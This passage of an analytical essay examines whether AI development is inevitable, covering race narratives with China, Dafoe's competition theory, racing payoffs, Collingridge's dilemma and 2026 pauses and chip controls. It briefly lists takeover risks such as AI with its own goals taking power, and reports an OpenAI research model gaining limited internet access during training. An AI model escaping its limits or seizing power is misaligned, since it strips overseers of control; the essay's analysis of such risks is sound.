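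Mechanize has an obvious interest in the argument. Besiroglu announced that it would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of all work", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks Mechanize needs talented recruits to believe its goal is inevitable.

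This commercial interest does not refute the argument, which depends on whether its examples are accurate and support the conclusion. Mechanize's founders may also have expected full automation before they started the company, since people who expect it are the most likely to start a company like that. Drago, on the other side, also has a commercial interest in his position, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of AI he recommends. Such interests are a good reason to check whether someone has chosen examples selectively.

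Drago adds that people who truly thought their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. This does not follow, because someone who expects full automation eventually may still work to bring it about sooner or to get a share of the profits.

The blog post *Water Above the Ocean* makes a more effective reply because its author is a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks that the way people produce things largely determines their kind of society. Rice, for example, needs irrigation that a large group controls, while wheat suits family farms. But the post points out that plenty of water never reaches the valley floor, and some stays frozen for over a million years, just as the Amish still exist despite all the incentives of modern life.

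The author also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Similarly, faster automation gives a society less time to prepare, so the people who speed it up are not "innocent agents of gravity". The author does not want to stop AI, and thinks that delaying self-driving cars will lead to deaths. This objection would hold even if Barnett and colleagues were right about every historical case, because it depends only on their own admission that people can affect the timing.

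### Determinism in AI manifestos

Some people who do not want AI to arrive quickly also use determinist language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The paper compares the texts' visions of the future, their social values, the role they give to science and technology, and their views on how much people can change what happens.

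They found a form of determinism in all three. MIRI treats catastrophe as almost certain unless governments build a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen presents free markets and new technology as the only route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequalities unless communities gain power over research.

This finding stretches the word "determinism". A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without treatment is not saying the death is inevitable. MIRI's warning is conditional in the same way, and its proposal makes sense only if people can stop AI development. DAIR explicitly defends the choice not to build a system. The comparison is more convincing in its narrower claim that each text presents its own remedy as the only one that could work and so draws attention away from others. Even that claim is based on only three documents and may not hold for the wider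 groups, and Oldenburg and Papyshev did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a study by Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) of government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that promises about AI can reinforce themselves, because investments create pressure for returns and governments have to deliver what they promised.

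Other critics see these arguments as a distraction. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) include inevitability among five "decoys" that draw attention away from the companies and investors accumulating wealth and power through AI. They think critics can unintentionally help the industry by debating the technology's future while ignoring its ownership and finance. People who argue about whether AI will arrive can also neglect who designs it, a concern Wajcman raised in her talk. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects cases of people defying the idea that they must adopt AI. These cases show that some people can choose not to adopt AI, though refusing to use a system does not stop a company from building it.

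### The race with China

A race claim holds that a company or country must build advanced AI quickly because otherwise a rival will. It includes a smaller inevitability claim, that the rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" here means that AI systems may not do what people want.

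In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win an AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, but disputes three assumptions behind the belief. The first is that a lead will last, and he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow developers down significantly, and he responds that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that the extra speed makes a country safer, whereas he argues that deregulation helps adversaries obtain dangerous capabilities, such as assistance with biological weapons.

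The shrinking gap shows that leads have been short so far, but many supporters of racing expect this to change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that these supporters think that once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. Past gaps cannot test that prediction, and somebody who believes it could treat a two per cent gap as a reason to hurry.

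A more basic objection is that the United States and China may not be in the same race. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". A race requires a rival who also wants to win, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the strong version of the story came almost entirely from people in the West. He thought the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, was mainly between American companies.

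Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes who has used the story of an AI race with China and for what. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI plan and used it to support every proposal.

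Companies have also cited the AI race to support opposite policies. Anthropic has argued that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead, while the chip maker Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. People who agree that there is a race still have to decide what winning means and what would help, and each company preferred the answer that suited its business or its view of AGI.

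Evidence of this kind can show who benefits from a race claim and which options the claim hides, such as a safety agreement with China, but it cannot show that the claim is false, because a company can profit from a true warning. For example, Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they do not make the article wrong.

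*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. By contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in 2024. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and plans can change or stay secret.

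Claiming that countries are in an AI race can start one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project that warn of this. In the summer of 2025, for example, the United States published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this opening sentence made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

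## Competition and the limits of steering

A country or company can end up in a race it did not want. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept this for technology in general. They write that technical change becomes "inevitable" when technologies belong to businesses competing in a market, because a firm that stands still will not survive. War and the threat of war "act coercively" in the same way, and those who fall behind can expect defeat.

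Competition from gas lighting helped shape the design of Thomas Edison's light bulb. Edison believed he had to sell electric light for no more than gas light cost, so he needed to save on copper wire, a crucial expense. A wire wastes power as heat, and the waste rises with the square of the current. A 100-watt bulb draws 2 amps at 50 volts but only 1 amp at 100 volts, so at the higher voltage a wire with a quarter of the copper wastes no more power. The higher-voltage bulb needs a filament with a resistance of 100 ohms instead of 25. Edison used known physics to work out that he needed high resistance, then searched for a suitable material by trial and error.

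This argument attributes the compulsion to competition rather than to the technology itself, but does not weaken it. A manager who understands that the pressure comes from rival firms still has to keep up with them. However, competitive pressure allows for a remedy that a law of nature would not, because governments can sometimes change the rules for every competitor at once.

But changing the rules in one country may not be enough. Soviet rules let managers avoid risky innovation, and MacKenzie and Wajcman think the resulting slowdown contributed to the collapse of the Soviet system.

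### Selection by competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of this kind of pressure, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It holds that strong military or economic competition selects for technologies that confer an advantage, whatever individuals want. The theory has three conditions:

- Groups such as firms or states compete intensely over a long period.
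- New technology makes new ways of organising people and machines possible.
- Some of these arrangements give an advantage to the groups that adopt them.

When all three hold, groups that adopt an advantageous arrangement outgrow the others, defeat them in war or are copied by them. MacKenzie and Wajcman reinterpret the story of the stirrup this way, attributing the outcome to military competition rather than to the stirrup itself.

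An invented example shows why the competition has to last. Suppose ten firms start at the same size and one of them adopts a new machine. Its output grows by 5 per cent a year, while the others grow by 2 per cent. After *t* years its output is (1/9) × (1.05/1.02)^*t* times that of the others combined. Even if no other firm ever buys the machine, the adopter accounts for half the industry's output after about 76 years and nine-tenths after about 152. If the machine let it grow by 10 per cent a year, it would reach half in about 29 years. The machine would spread faster still if other firms copied the adopter.

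A historian studying one of these firms for five years would find managers arguing about the machine and making a real choice, while an economist studying the whole industry over 150 years would find that the machine had displaced the older method almost everywhere. Both would be right, and Dafoe uses this difference in scale to reconcile the two sides of the dispute over determinism. The free choice seen in small-scale studies can coexist with a large-scale trend that nobody chose.

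Dafoe's theory better supports the claim that a type of technology will exist than the claim that it will take a particular form. Competition pushes rivals to adopt technologies that give them an advantage, but it doesn't determine which they choose among designs that provide the same advantage. The theory can therefore explain why both the United States and the Soviet Union built ballistic missiles, while leaving room for the missiles to differ.

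MacKenzie and Wajcman argue against neoclassical economists that selection takes time, and that when technology changes quickly, a strategy that succeeds today may soon fail. This argument also limits Dafoe's theory. If the machine in the example became obsolete after ten years, the adopter's share would have risen only from 10 to 13 per cent. Selection by growth alone therefore explains broad changes, such as mechanisation, better than it explains the success of any one machine.

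The historian Alex Roland objects more directly. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, he holds that the development of military technology is not inevitable, because people choose whether to invent it and then whether to use it. The paper adds that forecasts of AI gradually taking power from people include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out organised opposition. This criticism of the forecasts is fair, but it does not fully answer Dafoe, who can accept that some groups refuse a technology and still predict that they will lose to groups that adopt it. Opponents would have to change the competition itself, for example by winning rules that also bind their rivals.

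### Whether frontier AI fits the theory

AI companies compete, and the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national power. AI also makes new arrangements possible, and Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role that AI agents already have in writing the software for AI research. But the competition over general-purpose systems is only a few years old, so there has been little time for firms to disappear because they refused the technology. If competition is already forcing adoption, it must be doing so mainly through imitation and the fear of falling behind.

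The size of the advantage AI gives is less certain. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which slows any economic acceleration. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. These doubts matter little for ordinary uses of AI, because Dafoe's theory needs only an advantage, not an overwhelming one. The theory gives good reason to expect that most large firms and armies will use AI of some kind.

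The theory gives a weaker reason to expect AI that surpasses people at everything, because such a system might give its owner no advantage if the owner could not control it. But competition would not reliably prevent somebody from building it. Selection eliminates groups only after they have made a mistake, so it offers no protection from a mistake that destroys everybody the first time.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

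Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the belief that a country, usually the United States, should make speed its main aim in AI to reach AGI before its rivals. They identify four assumptions behind this belief: that AGI is feasible soon; that anyone with sole control of it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world; that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some rival is already racing or probably will.

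Together these assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column of the table gives Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs for one country. The right-hand column gives invented payoffs for a case in which racing is much more dangerous, even for a country that races alone.

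| What the two countries do | Payoff if racing pays | Payoff if racing is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country should race whatever it expects its rival to do. In the right-hand column, it should race only if it thinks the rival probably will. If *p* is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth 2 − *p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*, so racing is better only when *p* is above one half. The country's own conduct can also change *p*. Suppose the rival will race with a probability of 0.6 if this country races, but only 0.4 if it holds back. Racing is then worth 1.4 and holding back is worth 1.8.

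Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing to build AGI may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. They think cooperation or carefully designed deterrence can influence what the opponent does, and they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest.

Most of the argument depends on how dangerous racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They list five such risks:

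- AI with goals of its own takes power from people.
- A group that controls AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions accumulate until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that do what each user asks.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. But listing them does not show that racing increases them enough to change the payoffs. That depends on how much safety a country would give up for speed.

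Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers learn how to make AI safe mainly by studying capable systems, and such systems may soon do safety research themselves. If they are right, delay improves safety less than it seems to. But safety researchers also need time with each system before the next one arrives, and a race gives companies a reason to shorten that time.

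Rendall and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, add an argument from international relations. They warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same. States cannot easily count or measure an enemy's AI as they can its planes and missiles, so two countries might go to war because each expected to win. A state that feared a rival's AI would find its nuclear submarines might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear were baseless. Automation would leave less time to correct such mistakes, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. The other two dangers they describe are that the United States might lose the race and that people might lose control of AI altogether.

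If these arguments are right, racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner, but a government could still race because it wrongly believed its rival had already started or because it underestimated the danger. The practical task would then be to change what governments believe about each other, which is difficult when neither side can measure the other's AI.

### Who can steer, and when

Even if competition leaves room for choice, anyone trying to steer a technology has to deal with other people who want something else. MacKenzie and Wajcman say that in almost all the cases they know, no single force dominates the shaping of a technology. They take the personal computer as their model, drawing on the historian Paul Ceruzzi. Radicals of the 1960s and 1970s wanted to free computing from armies and corporations, while hobbyists wanted machines to play with. Teachers at Dartmouth College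 had developed the BASIC programming language so that students, including those in the humanities, could write programs. IBM, which dominated the market for large computers, entered the personal computer market late and lost much of its power, though Microsoft and Intel later gained near monopolies. Computers did reach a great many people, which was part of what the radicals wanted, but none of these groups got the industry it had planned.

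People who took no part in developing a technology are harder to take into account. MacKenzie and Wajcman quote Cowan's observation that the standard histories of technology had no index entry for the baby bottle, although it changed life for vast numbers of mothers and infants. Likewise, if people affected by an AI system had no say in its design, its records may not show what they would have preferred. A developer who wants to include them has to look for them before the design is settled.

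In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a problem with steering it. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use were still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee how badly it would pollute the air.

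In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma while neglecting his remedies. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer those that are cheap to abandon. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them take a long time to correct. The data centres that train frontier AI have most of these features. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle to control, since rivals can become so absorbed in improving one technology that they stop exploring alternatives. But he did not explain how to identify everyone a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over more powerful groups.

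The dilemma is less disabling than it first appears. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, so regulators need not understand everything about them. Where the risks are harder to calculate, as in aviation and nuclear power, engineers have built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations run a limited number of sites. The article estimates that the Chernobyl disaster will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, in addition to the roughly 35 deaths soon after it. By comparison, coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in the United States in 2010.

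Frontier AI has some of the features that made nuclear power manageable, because only a few organisations can afford to train the largest systems. In other ways it belongs with the article's hard cases, which include technologies with broad, poorly defined abilities and risks that depend on how people respond. A regulator can inspect a data centre much as it inspects a reactor, but it cannot list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose system.

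A group with enough knowledge and power to steer a technology would still have to decide what it wanted. In a critique published in 1991 and again in 1993, Winner complained that studies of how people construct technology avoid taking any moral or political position. Showing that a technology could have been different does not establish which version people should choose. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply in a footnote that the effects of technology are both socially negotiated and real. They argue that studying how people come to see something as risky does not imply indifference to whether it harms anyone.

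The reply answers the charge of indifference but gives no standard for choosing. MacKenzie and Wajcman want societies to shape technology democratically, among other political commitments, but they bring these commitments to their historical work rather than deriving them from it. Brey thinks most of Winner's criticisms concern the narrow scope of such studies, not their methods. He makes an exception for the complaint that looking closely at particular groups misses deeper causes of technical change. Dafoe's theory makes that complaint more specific, because a study of the groups around one machine can easily miss the competition that constrains them all.

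### Pauses, controls and copies in 2026

Events in 2026 show how much choice AI developers and governments had in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause affected only timing, by less than two weeks, but OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, which changes the form of at least the training process. The case fits Collingridge's account in that the company learned of the problem from an incident, but the correction was quick.

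OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The model already existed, so the decision was about whether to release it to the public. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public's wait was extended by weeks. The decision also shaped the form of AI if it made the successor behave better, but showing this would require comparing the two models on the same tests. Either way, competition did not force OpenAI to release every model it could.

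The US government has tried to slow its rival instead. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, published that month. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get around import limits on the chips. One such developer, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

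That affects timing and which country gets a given ability first. The rule could eventually influence the form of the technology as well. If computing power becomes scarcer in China, developers there will have more reason to design models that need less of it, just as Habakkuk thought expensive labour encouraged labour-saving machines in America. But the rule isn't evidence that governments can escape competition, because slowing a rival is one of the two priorities that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing.

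Imitators limit how long any single company's restraint can last. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A short lag makes it hard for a company to keep an ability out of circulation after releasing a model that has it. It also affects the form AI takes, because people can modify a model they have downloaded, and its maker cannot take it back.

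The three-month figure measures timing and does not prove that the same abilities would have appeared without the leaders. Raschka compared publicly available models, so his calculation does not show how soon anyone would match a model that a company kept private. A pause by the leaders would also slow the followers if they learn partly from the leaders' products. But if the followers could make the same advances alone, a pause by one company would mostly change who made them first.
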